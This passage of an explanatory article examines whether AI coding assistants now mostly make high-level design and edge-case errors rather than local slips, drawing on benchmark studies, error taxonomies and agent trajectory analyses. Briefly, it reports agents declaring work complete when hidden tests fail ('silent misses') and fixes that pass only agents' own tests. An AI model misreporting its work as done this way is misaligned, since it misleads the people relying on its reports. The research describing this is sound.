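# Whether AI coding assistants write locally correct code but miss high-level edge cases

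## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

AI coding assistants write or change program code on request, in response to instructions in ordinary language. Each relies on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and code to produce more of both. Many assistants, including Codex, Claude Code and OpenHands, now work as coding agents, which also read a project's files, run commands and tests, and decide when the work is done. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about the subject, defines agents by a loop in which a model writes code and other tools compile, run or test it.

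During 2025 and 2026, a view took hold among engineers that AI coding assistants had largely stopped making small mistakes, such as a missing bracket or a wrong condition, and that their remaining failures concerned design and situations nobody had spelled out. The claim became widely known through Apiiro's *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (2025), which reported 76% fewer trivial syntax errors and 153% more architectural design flaws. Andrej Karpathy wrote in January 2026 that the mistakes were now "subtle conceptual errors" rather than simple syntax errors, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, Addy Osmani, writing as addyo, described code that looked right in review but broke three commits later, when someone changed a neighbouring system. Em Chu, a compiler engineer quoted in Luu's *Agentic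 test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, finds models "painfully bad" at the what-if questions people ask when they write tests.

Karpathy and Osmani describe a change over time, while Chu compares models with people. Checking any of these claims requires defining some terms first.

### Specifications, tests and pull requests

A specification describes what the software should do. It may be a one-sentence chat message or a long document, and it rarely covers everything. An edge case is an input or situation at the limit of what the code must handle, where ordinary behaviour may fail, such as an empty list, a payment of zero, or a customer who cancels twice.

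Programmers use tests to check code against a specification. A unit test runs one small piece of the program, usually a function, on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. Researchers who grade coding agents also use hidden tests, which the agent cannot see and so cannot fit its code to. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) run hidden tests every time an agent submits work. If the submission fails the tests for the request it was meant to fulfill, they call the failure a silent miss, because the agent has reported the work as complete. If a test that passed before the submission fails after it, they count a regression.

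In companies and open-source projects, new code usually arrives as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others review before it joins the main codebase. Errors can therefore surface while the agent is still working, in review, or after the code is in use. The point at which a researcher counts them matters a good deal.

### Three levels of error

Suppose a shop asks for a function that refunds any amount up to what the customer paid, and for another that cancels an order and returns the money. An assistant might produce this:

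```python
def refund(order, amount):
    if amount <= 0 or amount > order.paid:
        raise ValueError("invalid amount")
    send_money(order.customer, amount)

def cancel(order):
    refund(order, order.paid)
    order.status = "cancelled"
```

If the assistant had typed `>=` instead of `>`, the function would reject a full refund. That would be a local error, a mistake visible within a few lines or one function. A reader could spot it without knowing anything else about the shop, and a unit test that refunds the full price would expose it.

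The code as printed has no such mistake. For a $100 order, it refunds $30 or $100 on request, rejects a request for $130, and refunds $100 on cancellation. Unit tests for all four cases pass. But a customer who gets $30 back for a damaged item and then cancels receives $130 in total, because nothing records the earlier refund. This is a scenario-level error. Each function works correctly on its own, and the failure appears only in a particular sequence of events.

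A programmer can fix the bug with a line or two, by storing the amount already refunded and having `cancel` refund only the rest. But this fix fails if the shop has already refunded the whole $100, because the rest is then zero, `refund` rejects a zero amount, and the order can no longer be cancelled.

Now suppose the shop runs two services. The support desk's software issues partial refunds, the order system handles cancellations, and each keeps its own running total. Each service checks its own total correctly, but the order system has no record of the $30 and again pays out $100. Adding a condition to `refund` or `cancel` can't fix this as long as each service checks only its own total. Somebody has to decide which service holds the true total and make the other one use it. This is an architectural error, which is an error in how the parts of a system are divided, connected or kept consistent.

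The same problem occurs in real shops. VTEX's *The system does not allow multiple cancellation with giftcard*, a help page of an e-commerce platform, describes gift-card orders in which a partial refund followed by a full one returns more than the customer paid. A payment company's checks can change the effect of such a bug. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a merchant can issue several refunds against a charge, but never more in total than the original amount. If the shop's refunds went through Stripe, the $100 request would fail after the first $30 refund. The shop would lose nothing, but the customer would still be owed $70 and the order would stay open. A test that looked only for overpayment would miss this. A cap on the total also doesn't stop every duplicate refund. Wix's *About Preventing Unintended Refunds* warns that when two copies of the same partial refund arrive,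 the server processes both. One cause it lists is a merchant working from a page with outdated charge information, which is a small-scale case of the two-totals problem.

A fix made in the wrong place is also an architectural error. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) gives an example from Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, in which a figure's resolution doubled when a program loaded it from a saved copy on an M1 Mac. In the attempt the paper examines, the agent adjusted the scaling in four files of display code, but the correct fix changed three lines in the code that saves the figure. None of 19 agents solved the problem. As with the refund, the correct fix was tiny, so how much of the system someone has to look at before the failure shows is a better guide to the level of an error than the length of its fix.

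### Three readings of the claim

Below, "high-level errors" means both scenario-level and architectural errors. People who say that coding assistants now make mainly high-level errors may mean any of three things, and each requires different evidence.

People who make this claim may mean that most of the errors left in AI-written code are high-level. A researcher can test this by collecting errors from such code and sorting them into local and high-level ones. The test doesn't require a comparison with human code or with code from an older model.

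The claim may mean that AI-written code has relatively more high-level errors than human code. Testing this requires comparing the AI's errors with those in human code for similar work, judged in the same way, because people make design mistakes too. The few comparisons so far have had conflicting results. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reviews work by Larsen and Moghaddam that found no change in the number of architectural smells (structural warning signs in a codebase) after Java projects adopted agents. It also reviews other research that found that the structure of agent-written code decays faster than that of human-written code over long iterative tasks.

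People who make this claim may instead mean that local errors have fallen faster than high-level ones. Testing for that trend requires several generations of models on the same tasks. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) comes close, but it compares models of different strength rather than different dates. The study used a model to sort failed attempts at SWE-Bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects, by the stage at which each attempt went wrong. With the smaller Nemotron-3 30B, 56% of the failed runs never found the right file. With Nemotron-3 550B and Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B, most failed runs reached the right file and the right lines but got the fix wrong. The mix of failures therefore changes with capability, but it is harder to say whether it changes in the direction of the claim. Finding the right file takes some grasp of the whole project,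 and a wrong fix in the right place could be anything from an incorrect condition to a forgotten scenario.

The three readings can come apart, as some invented figures show.

| Errors per 1,000 changes | Local | High-level | High-level share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older AI model | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Newer AI model | 20 | 15 | 43% |
| Human developers | 10 | 15 | 60% |

Between the two models, local errors fall by three quarters and high-level errors by one quarter. The high-level share of errors therefore more than doubles, from 20 in 100 to 15 in 35, and anyone who saw only the shares might conclude that design had got worse. In this example, it is true that local errors have fallen faster, but false that most of the remaining errors are high-level. It is also false that AI-written code has relatively more high-level errors than human code, because the rate is the same and the share is lower.

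A share is the fraction of known errors that belong to one kind. A rate is the number of errors for a given amount of work, and a team needs a rate to know how often to expect trouble. Rates can also mislead, because the amount of work has changed. Osmani cites figures from Faros AI and Google's DORA research showing that teams that use AI heavily merge 98% more pull requests, and that the average pull request is 154% larger. If a team went from 1,000 changes to 1,980 while its rate of high-level errors fell from 20 to 15 per 1,000 changes, it would see about 30 of these errors instead of 20. If each change is also two and a half times as long, the error rate per change and the error rate per line of code may well move in opposite directions.

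### Errors that fit two levels

Errors can be hard to classify as local or high-level. A missing null check, where a function fails because a value it expects is absent, is local in that one line of code fixes it. But if the value is absent only because a customer deleted their account between placing an order and requesting a refund, the error is also a failure to handle a high-level edge case.

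Researchers classify missed edge cases differently. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, list "missing edge/corner-case handling" under localized logic errors and note that the fix is often just a null check. Du, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Programming Language Techniques for Bridging LLM Code Generation Semantic Gaps*, group missing edge cases with functional errors, which they rank among the hardest to catch. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) classifies reading past the end of a list as a runtime error, but attributes it to models handling edge cases and constraints badly. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of changes to business-management software, uses the label "Incomplete Fix" for a missed edge case, a missed validation path and a change that was not made everywhere it was needed, though these could belong to three different levels.

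Whether missing edge cases count as local or high-level errors can greatly change the totals. Tufano and colleagues found 71 cases of an unsuitable algorithm or strategy and 65 localized logic errors, 44 of which were missing edge cases. If the unsuitable algorithms count as high-level and the localized errors as local, 52% of the 136 errors are high-level. If the 44 edge cases also count as high-level, the share rises to 85%.

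People also disagree about how to label individual cases. Tufano and colleagues report that two team members labelled each item independently, and that for commits (saved sets of code changes) they chose exactly the same labels only 40% of the time and agreed on at least the broadest category 65% of the time. The team settled the differences afterwards, and some disagreement was inevitable with 87 types of issue to choose from. Still, a gap of a few percentage points between the shares in two such studies means little.

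### What compilers and tests remove first

Other tools remove many errors before anyone counts the ones in finished code, and they remove local errors most easily. A compiler, which translates source code into something a machine can run, rejects broken syntax and usually points to the line, but it accepts code that refunds $130 on a $100 order.

Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, measured this effect. They gave 16 language models 699 small C programming tasks, first with a single attempt and then with any compiler errors returned to the model so it could try again, for up to five rounds. The share of programs that compiled rose for every model, by 5 to 79 percentage points. On the tasks that gained most, syntax errors fell by about 75% and undefined references by 87%. About two thirds of these undefined references came from programs without a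 main function, where a C program starts, and the rest came from calls to undefined functions.

The researchers also checked by hand whether the programs for three tasks did their job, 48 written with the compiler and 48 without. With the compiler, incorrect programs fell from 26 to 14, but correct ones rose only from 12 to 16, a difference that Kjellberg and colleagues do not consider significant. Most of the gain was in partly correct programs, which ran and made a recognisable attempt but lacked something crucial. These rose from 10 to 18. The models were open ones with 135 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and every program was a single file, so the exact numbers will not carry over to current agents. The mechanism should still apply, because agents by definition run compilers and tests.

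The high-level share of errors can rise even when the model is no better at programming. The older model in the table above makes 80 local and 20 high-level errors. If a compiler removes three quarters of the local ones, the high-level share goes from 20% to 50%. The cause of the rise hardly matters to a team that receives the finished code, because the mix of errors that reaches it really has changed, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether models now make fewer small mistakes.

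Review filters the code again. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers more than 33,000 pull requests from five coding agents. Among the pull requests that reviewers examined and rejected, the main reasons included build failures, duplicates and unwanted features. A count of errors in merged code excludes those build failures.

People filter out some high-level errors too, when they are obvious enough. Tufano and colleagues examined commits that repaired AI-written code and conversations in which developers pointed out a mistake to ChatGPT. An unsuitable algorithm or strategy appeared 54 times in 453 exchanges, about 12%, but only 7 times in 230 commits, about 3%. They explain the difference by saying that developers seldom commit code whose overall logic is visibly wrong. The refund function would get through, because it looks correct until a customer with a partial refund cancels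 the order.

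## Classified errors on short programming tasks

Most classifications of AI coding errors come from short tasks, in which a model writes a function, a class or a single-file program from a description. The tasks come with tests, and researchers can give the same tasks to many models. Nobody reviews the code, and the model often has no compiler, so these errors reflect the model's unaided output more closely than the errors that reach a company's codebase do.

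### How researchers build an error taxonomy

An error taxonomy is a list of defined error types. To make one, researchers have models attempt a set of problems, run the solutions against tests, and keep those that fail. People then read some of the failures and assign each to a type, using categories from earlier work or new ones they develop as they read. Usually two people do this separately, measure how often they agree, and discuss the cases where they differ. If there are too many failures to read, a language model labels the rest.

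In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos collected 86,726 programs that had failed to compile or had crashed, and two experts labelled 600 of them. A program that fails to compile can have several errors at once. For these programs the researchers measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels that both experts chose divided by the number that either chose. If one expert marks a missing import and an undeclared variable, and the other marks only the missing import, the index is 1/2. The experts scored about 0.8. Each crash had a single label, so there the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

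κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the experts agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each expert used each label. Kappa was about 0.62. If chance agreement were 30%, for example, this would mean the experts agreed on about 73% of cases.

GPT-4.1-mini then labelled the whole collection. On the 600 programs, its labels exactly matched the experts' 81% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and whether the program had crashed or failed to compile. It tended to attribute any segmentation fault (a crash caused by accessing memory the program isn't allowed to use) to reading past the end of a list. Correcting for such biases did not change the overall trends.

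### The taxonomies of 2024

Much older models already showed something like the claimed pattern in their errors. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) covers CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex, an early OpenAI model that shares its name with the current agent. Missing corner cases (edge cases) was the second most common error overall, at 15% of the faulty programs, behind misread instructions at 21%. Its share was 6% for CodeGen, 20% for PanGu-Coder and 24% for Codex, the strongest of the three, for which it was the most common error. CodeGen had the highest shares of syntax errors and silly mistakes. These are all shares of faulty programs, so they don't show that Codex missed more edge cases than CodeGen on the same tasks.

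*Where Do Large Language Models Fail When Generating Code?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) analysed the wrong answers that six models gave to HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the much smaller InCoder-1.3B, according to PromptHub's *Using LLMs for Code Generation*. The paper classified each error by both its meaning, such as a missing condition, and its form in the code, such as a wrong function argument. PromptHub calls missing conditions "high-level logical mistakes", although such a condition usually takes up one line of one function.

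### Programs that fail to compile or crash

*Unreliable in Practice?*, published in August 2026, examines programs written to solve 1,651 contest-style problems. Seven models wrote five solutions to each problem in each of four languages (C++, Java, C and Rust), at first without a compiler or any other tool.

With the plain prompt, type mismatches and missing imports made up 64% of the compile errors. A third of the errors were type mismatches, such as a Java program that combined an ordinary number with a BigInteger, a type for very large numbers. Another 30% were missing imports, where a program uses something from a library without the line that loads it. Missing imports accounted for 57% of the compile errors in C++ but only 8% in Java, which loads its basic library automatically.

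Among the crashes, 41% came from reading or writing outside the bounds of a list or other structure, 20% from numbers too large for their type, and 17% from wrong assumptions about the format of the input. In one Java program, a loop reads entry i−2 of a list without checking that i is at least 2. When i is 1, the program tries to read entry −1 and crashes. Like a missing null check, this mistake is both a local error and a missed edge case.

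Stronger models made far fewer of these errors:

| Model | Compile errors, C++ | Of these, missing imports | Crashes, Java | Of these, out of bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen2.5:14b | 2,486 | 1,331 | 924 | 460 |
| qwen2.5-coder:7b | 1,211 | 620 | 913 | 435 |
| deepseek-coder-v2:16b | 1,019 | 571 | 772 | 343 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 970 | 542 | 548 | 248 |
| gemini-2.0-flash | 571 | 532 | 417 | 168 |
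| gpt-4.1-mini | 347 | 198 | 345 | 136 |
| gpt-oss:120b | 102 | 1 | 132 | 55 |

Each model wrote 8,255 C++ programs with this prompt. There was roughly one compile error for every three programs from qwen2.5:14b and one for every 80 from gpt-oss:120b. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos conclude that all models frequently make trivial mistakes such as missing imports, but their figures hardly support this for gpt-oss:120b, which left out only one import in all its C++ programs. Crashes fell by a factor of seven, compared with 24 for compile errors, and out-of-bounds errors remained between 39% and 50% of the total for every model. The comparison is rough because the languages differ, but it fits the idea that the most mechanical errors disappear first.

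Shares can mislead here too. Recursion errors, in which a function keeps calling itself until the program runs out of stack memory, make up 9% of the Java crashes from qwen2.5:14b and 30% of those from GPT-4.1-mini. The counts are much closer, at 85 and 103, because GPT-4.1-mini's code had fewer Java crashes overall.

When a program failed, the model received feedback and could try again up to twice. It fixed missing imports in 80% of cases, but only 12% of the programs with this error then passed all their tests, while the other 68% failed for another reason. Type mismatches were harder to fix, with 34% remaining and 8% of the programs passing. Of the programs that had crashed, roughly 60% to 75% still crashed or no longer compiled, depending on the type of error, and at most about 10% passed. A compile error can therefore hide other errors. A program that lacks an import may also use the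 wrong algorithm, but tests can't reveal this until the import is added.

The researchers excluded programs that printed a wrong answer or took too long, because classifying them requires judging what the program was supposed to do. Most wrong algorithms fall into this excluded group, as would the $130 refund on a $100 order. These data cannot be used to compare the numbers of local and high-level errors, because the researchers removed most of the high-level ones before counting.

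The same mistake can be counted as a crash in one language but not in another. In the researchers' setup, Rust stops a program when a number grows too large for its type, whereas C, C++ and Java continue with a wrong value. Such overflows make up 44% of the Rust crashes and 4% to 5% of the crashes in the other languages.

The models are also well behind current ones. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more than 1,000 contest problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash solves 44%, GPT-4.1 mini 58% and gpt-oss-120b 83%, according to Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1 led in September 2026 with 91%. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have levelled off.

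### Classes from real projects

Unlike contest problems, most software is not self-contained. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on 400 Python classes from open-source projects. A class groups data with the functions, called methods, that work on it. The researchers deleted the code inside the methods, kept the names and descriptions, and asked the models to write the missing code. The models passed 25% to 34% of the tests, compared with 84% to 88% on ClassEval, a benchmark whose classes other researchers had written specifically for it.

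Rahman and colleagues recorded about 25,700 errors across all their experiments, none of them syntax errors. Of these, 44% were AttributeErrors, where the program tried to use an attribute or method that an object did not have. Another 22% were TypeErrors, where an operation received the wrong kind of value. Only 19% were AssertionErrors, where a result differed from the one specified in the test.

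On ClassEval, 72% of the errors were failed checks and about 4% were attribute or type errors. On the real classes, around 70% were attribute or type errors.

This may be weaker evidence against the claim than it appears. A wrong attribute name is a very local error, and GPT-5 was a new model when the researchers tested it, but the models saw only the outline of one class and nothing else from the project. Python programmers usually create an object's attributes inside its methods, and the researchers had deleted that code. If the original class stored its results under one name and the model picked another, a test that looks for the original name will fail even if the new code is consistent.

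The tests add to the problem, because the tool Pynguin generated them from the original code. They covered 59% of the branches (the alternative paths through a program) in the real classes and 93% in ClassEval. The thoroughness of the tests affects results on any benchmark. Rahman and colleagues mention that other researchers lowered pass rates on HumanEval by 19% to 29% just by adding more tests.

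Rahman and colleagues checked whether links to other code explained the low scores. The gap between ClassEval and the real classes was nearly as large for classes with few such links, which suggests that the real classes were harder in themselves. But they accept that they can't separate this difficulty from the lack of project context, because no model had any. When they gave models examples of similar code along with incomplete descriptions, attribute errors fell from 639 to 579 across the three models whose error mix changed most clearly, while import errors rose from 2 to 7 because some of the borrowed code relied on libraries that weren't available. An exception type shows where a program stopped, but the cause may be in a file the model never saw. A coding agent that could open the neighbouring files and run the program would probably avoid many more of these errors.

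### Tasks that every model failed

In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) gave 865 tasks from four benchmarks to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, and examined only the 114 tasks that all six failed. Of these, 76 came from BigCodeBench-Hard, whose tasks make heavy use of software libraries, and 35 from LiveCodeBench.

| Failure pattern | HumanEval and MBPP | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench-Hard |
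|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed or incomplete algorithm | 1 | 31 | 35 |
| Mistook the task for a different problem | 1 | 20 | 24 |
| Wrong output format | 0 | 10 | 32 |
| Mishandled edge case | 1 | 1 | 27 |

A task can appear in several rows because the models did not all fail in the same way. No row covers syntax errors, missing imports or type mismatches. The closest error to a small slip is a wrong output format, as when a LiveCodeBench task required digits in quotation marks and the models omitted the marks. The models also misread tasks. One HumanEval problem asks whether a string of square brackets contains a valid nested pair, but all six models checked whether the brackets balance, which is a much more familiar problem.

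Nearly all the mishandled edge cases were in BigCodeBench-Hard. In one task, the program had to convert the files in a folder to another format, and every model's code ignored files in subfolders. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the user wanted. Sharifloo and colleagues found many such BigCodeBench-Hard tasks, with vague instructions and very specific tests. Claude Sonnet 4 failed more of them than the weaker Llama 3.3 70B (109 against 101). In one, Claude failed because it skipped two reserved addresses, as is usual in networking, while Llama passed because it took the instructions literally and went through every address.

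So some of these 27 failures come from unstated requirements, and a better programmer might fail the same tests. On LiveCodeBench, where the problem statements are precise, the researchers classified only one task under edge cases. The contrast may be a little exaggerated, because an algorithm that breaks on an extreme input could also be classified as flawed or incomplete.

### Comparing models with people

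*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, June 2025) contains the closest comparison between AI and human errors on short tasks. The paper introduces a harder benchmark of 584 programming contest problems, built with the help of international olympiad medallists. The medallists went line by line through 125 failed submissions by o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025, and 125 by human contestants with similar ratings.

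Among these submissions, o3-mini made 34 more errors in algorithm logic than the human contestants did. It made 25 fewer errors in implementation logic, where the idea is sound but the code doesn't carry it out correctly. Only people forgot to set starting values or got the input and output format wrong, and o3-mini's programs almost never crashed. Each side had 125 failures, so these are differences in the mix of errors, not in how often each type occurs. But contestants with ratings similar to the model's should solve similar problems about as often as it does, so the differences in error rates are probably similar.

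People could run their programs on the sample inputs in the problem statement before submitting. o3-mini could not run code, and it had 45 more submissions that failed on those samples than people did. Access to a terminal would have exposed these failures, and might have helped it correct some of its 34 extra algorithm errors.

Every model in the benchmark, including o4-mini-high, the best of them at the time, did badly on problems that require working through many separate cases. Zheng and colleagues read the answers and found that models often failed to identify or handle the edge cases. This is closer to the claim than anything in the compile-error data. But a wrong algorithm is not quite what engineers mean by a design failure, because it may sit in a single 20-line function, and a test of that function alone may expose it.

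### How far newer models have moved

In June 2025, o4-mini-high solved 83% of the easy problems in LiveCodeBench Pro on the first attempt, 54% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. By September 2026, GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, had solved 84% of the LiveCodeBench Pro problems used in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), and the older gpt-oss-120b had solved 66%. The 2025 and 2026 figures aren't directly comparable, because the benchmark adds new problems over time and the 2026 scores combine all levels of difficulty, but the improvement is clearly large.

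Results from live contests are similar. At the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest in September 2025, GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems and an experimental OpenAI model solved the last (Willison, 2025). In July 2026, an OpenAI system solved all five algorithm problems at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). A year earlier, OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter that division. Ficek and colleagues ran their own system on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best human scored 498.27.

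Errors of reasoning have therefore become much rarer on contest problems too. It was reasonable to say that o3-mini wrote clean code but couldn't work out a difficult algorithm, but this is wrong for the best systems of 2026. However, these results are only scores. Nobody involved sorted the remaining failures as the medallists did, so the results don't show whether implementation errors or reasoning errors fell faster. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which describes a model with about 30 billion parameters, gives some idea of what was still hard for a small model in March 2026: problems where the program must construct an object with certain properties or exchange messages with the judge, and problems that require guessing a pattern.

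Part of the improvement comes from feedback that software teams seldom have. In the general version of their method, Ficek and colleagues run five rounds, each time generating up to 200 programs, submitting ten, and using the scores to guide the next round. On the 2025 olympiad, this raised the smaller of their two models from 291 points to 468. The scores come from tests that the organisers wrote to catch every wrong solution they could think of, and human contestants also receive these scores. But feedback doesn't explain all of the improvement. According to the *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), Seed 2.0 Pro reached gold-medal level in five contests in late 2025 without tools or feedback, with up to eight independent attempts per problem.

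### What short tasks leave out

Short tasks are good evidence on local errors because a model that forgets imports or mixes up types will do so even in a 30-line program. The stronger models rarely make such errors on these tasks, even without a compiler, so the decline in local errors isn't only a result of tools fixing them afterwards.

These tasks cannot produce architectural errors, because a single function has no parts to divide or keep consistent, and there is only one file in which to put a fix. Classes come a little closer, because their methods share data and one call can make the next one go wrong. A class with `refund` and `cancel` methods could contain the bug that pays out $130. But the real classes in Rahman and colleagues' collection had only about three methods on average, and Pynguin is designed to find inputs that reach more of the code, not to simulate what a customer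 might do.

Edge cases are also easier to find in a contest problem than in a shop's software. A contest problem gives the range of every input and defines the right answer for all of them, so a careful reader can work out the edge cases from the text. Someone could turn the refund bug into a contest problem in which the program reads a list of partial refunds and cancellations and prints how much the shop pays out, without any customer receiving more than they paid. A current model would almost certainly solve it, because the instructions would mention partial refunds and cancellations together, which nobody had thought to do in the original request.

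## How agents fail on whole repositories and projects

A repository holds all the files of a software project, often thousands of them, and a coding agent has to work out which ones matter. A problem that a user reports in one file may have its cause in another, and a new feature may need changes in dozens of files that the user never mentions. Agents can therefore make architectural errors that are impossible in short tasks. Their failures are also harder to explain, because a run may go wrong at any of a hundred steps.

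### How researchers diagnose a failed run

Each run leaves a log, which researchers call a trajectory, of the files the agent opened, the edits it made, the commands it ran and their results. Many tasks come from changes that a project's developers have already made, and those changes serve as a reference solution that the agent cannot see. Researchers use hidden tests to check whether the agent's changes work.

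Suppose the shop with two services asks an agent to stop customers from receiving too much money. The developers' fix makes the order system read the support desk's record of refunds. The agent instead adds a condition to `cancel`, and the hidden tests fail. Two different mistakes could have produced this same code. To tell which one occurred, a researcher can compare the agent's changes with the developers' and then go back through the log to find where the agent first departed from what the fix required. If the agent never opened the support desk's code, its search failed, and that led to the useless condition. If it opened the code, found the second total and still edited only `cancel`, it searched successfully but chose the wrong place to make the fix.

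Diagnosing every failure like this takes a lot of reading, so researchers take shortcuts. *Beyond Resolution Rates* compares the best agents' changes with the developers' and names the difference. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relies mostly on fixed rules, such as checking whether the agent edited every file that the developers did. Simple rules can't detect misread requirements and bad plans, so a language model judges those. The model isn't given the reference solution or the outcome, and it must cite the steps that support its verdict.

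Labels are most reliable when they describe something visible in the code. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), two PhD students independently classified AI-written patches (sets of code changes) as working, empty, incomplete or simply wrong, and they always agreed.

Causes are harder to agree on. *Beyond Resolution Rates* gives no agreement figure for its labels. Peng and colleagues do not report checking their labels against human judgments, and they warn that a different judge might assign the same failure to a different cause. In *ProjDevBench*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a language model matched human reviewers 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. But they were judging whether the code broke an explicit rule, such as a ban on certain libraries, not why it failed.

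### Right file, wrong fix

*Beyond Resolution Rates*, from April 2026, covers 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. There were 55 problems that no agent solved. For 12 of them, the developers' own fix changed only one file and at most ten lines. Human annotators had estimated that four of these 12 would take less than 15 minutes to fix and the other eight less than an hour.

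The best-performing agents found the right file in all 12 failed cases. In one, the agent abandoned a correct fix partway through, and in another it lacked the necessary knowledge of TeX, a typesetting language. The researchers attribute the other ten failures to "architectural judgment", meaning the agent made its fix in the wrong part of the program or misjudged how widely the fix should apply. In one case, the agent changed the code that called a function when the function itself was at fault. In another, it added behaviour where the developers had removed some. The agents' fixes ran and passed the tests the agents had written themselves.

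One of the ten is the Matplotlib problem described earlier, in which a figure's resolution doubles when a program reloads it. On a high-density screen, Matplotlib doubles the number of dots per inch to make the picture sharp and keeps the original number in a separate variable. But when a program saves the figure, it saves the doubled number. If a figure is created at 200 dots per inch, the saved copy contains 400. When the program loads the copy, it treats 400 as the original and doubles it to 800. Saving and loading again gives 1,600.

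No single step is obviously wrong, since the screen needs the larger number and a saved copy should normally contain the figure's current values. The failure appears only when someone displays a figure, saves it and loads it again, which makes it a scenario-level error. In simplified form, the developers' fix adds one instruction to the method that collects the values to save:

```python
state["_dpi"] = state["_original_dpi"]
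```

The best agent took 61 steps. It opened the file containing this method and correctly worked out that the resolution was doubling, but edited the display code instead. Even if that edit had worked on one kind of screen, the saving code could still have stored a number meant only for the display.

### Selection and hindsight

The way the researchers chose the 12 tasks makes a result like ten out of 12 likely, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds that the remaining errors are high-level. They took only tasks that all 19 agents had failed, which removes nearly all random slips. If each agent had an even chance of making a slip on a task, all 19 would do so about once in 500,000 tasks. Agents that share a model are not fully independent, but a forgotten import or a reversed condition would still rarely make them all fail. In the remaining tasks, all the agents go wrong for some common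 reason. The researchers also required a short fix, which removes tasks that are hard because they need a lot of code.

The 12 tasks also account for only about 230 of the roughly 4,100 failed runs in the study. The most successful agent, which used Claude Opus 4.5, failed about 104 tasks, and these 12 were about one in nine of them. The other failures may well have a different mix of causes.

The hidden tests could be part of the problem too. The researchers compared the 12 unsolved tasks with 25 that also had short fixes but that every agent had solved. The fixes were about the same size, but the unsolved tasks had twice as many tests for the new behaviour, 2.4 on average against 1.2. More tests leave more chances to fail on something the problem report did not mention, as happened in many of the BigCodeBench-Hard tasks that Sharifloo and colleagues examined. For one Django task, the researchers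 contrast the fix proposed in the issue with a redesign, which suggests that the agent followed the proposal and the developers chose something else. Extra tests cannot explain every case, because three of the 12 tasks had only one test for the new behaviour.

Hindsight also affects the labels, because once a researcher has seen the developers' fix, any failed fix elsewhere looks like a misjudgment about location. One of the ten failures is described only as "wrong control flow", which could mean a single incorrect condition. A fairer test would include successful runs and hide the outcomes from the labelers. If agents often solved problems by editing a different part of the program than the developers did, an unusual location would be weak evidence of bad judgment.

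These objections don't undermine the Matplotlib case, because the saved copy contains the wrong number whichever fix the developers preferred. *Beyond Resolution Rates* therefore shows that capable agents make architectural errors on problems with tiny fixes, though it can't show that most of their errors are architectural.

### Missing parts of large changes

Peng and colleagues tested much larger changes in September 2026. Their benchmark, LoLBench, contains 100 tasks from 29 large software systems, including Kubernetes and the standard version of Python. In each task, the agent receives a proposal that people in the project wrote before they made the change. One proposes replacing Python's parser, which reads a program's text and works out its structure. The average proposal has about 5,000 words, and the average reference solution changes about 5,500 lines in 65 files.

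The researchers tested 28 agents by combining six models with five frameworks, the programs that run a model's commands and manage what it sees. Two combinations were unavailable. The best two agents, both using Anthropic's Opus 5, solved 14% of the tasks, and the median agent solved 2%. Partial progress was greater, with Opus 5 in Claude Code completing 26% of the sections in the proposals and passing 53% of the tests for new behaviour.

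Large failures usually have several causes, so Peng and colleagues divide each one among all the labels that apply. A high-confidence label has a weight of 1 and a medium-confidence label has a weight of 0.6. If a failure has one of each, the first gets 1/1.6, or 62.5%, and the second gets 37.5%. On average, the failures divide as follows.

| Stage at fault | Share of failure |
|---|---|
| Finding the relevant code | 33% |
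| Editing it | 27% |
| Checking the result | 15% |
| Repairing the code after a failed check | 12% |
| Understanding the requirements | 6% |
| Planning | 6% |
| Using tools | Under 1% |

The label for missing context across modules (the larger parts of a system) accounts for nearly all of the first row and 32% of all failure. This figure is not the share of failed tasks that had the problem, which may be much higher because some tasks may have had other problems too.

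The label also covers more than its name suggests. A run receives it if the agent edited some of the files that the developers changed but missed others. An agent that knew about all 65 files it had to change but stopped early would receive the label. So would an agent that chose a sensible design using different files but failed because of a wrong condition. If an agent edits every file and the tests still fail, the run is labeled an incorrect patch, even if it failed because the agent misunderstood how the modules work together.

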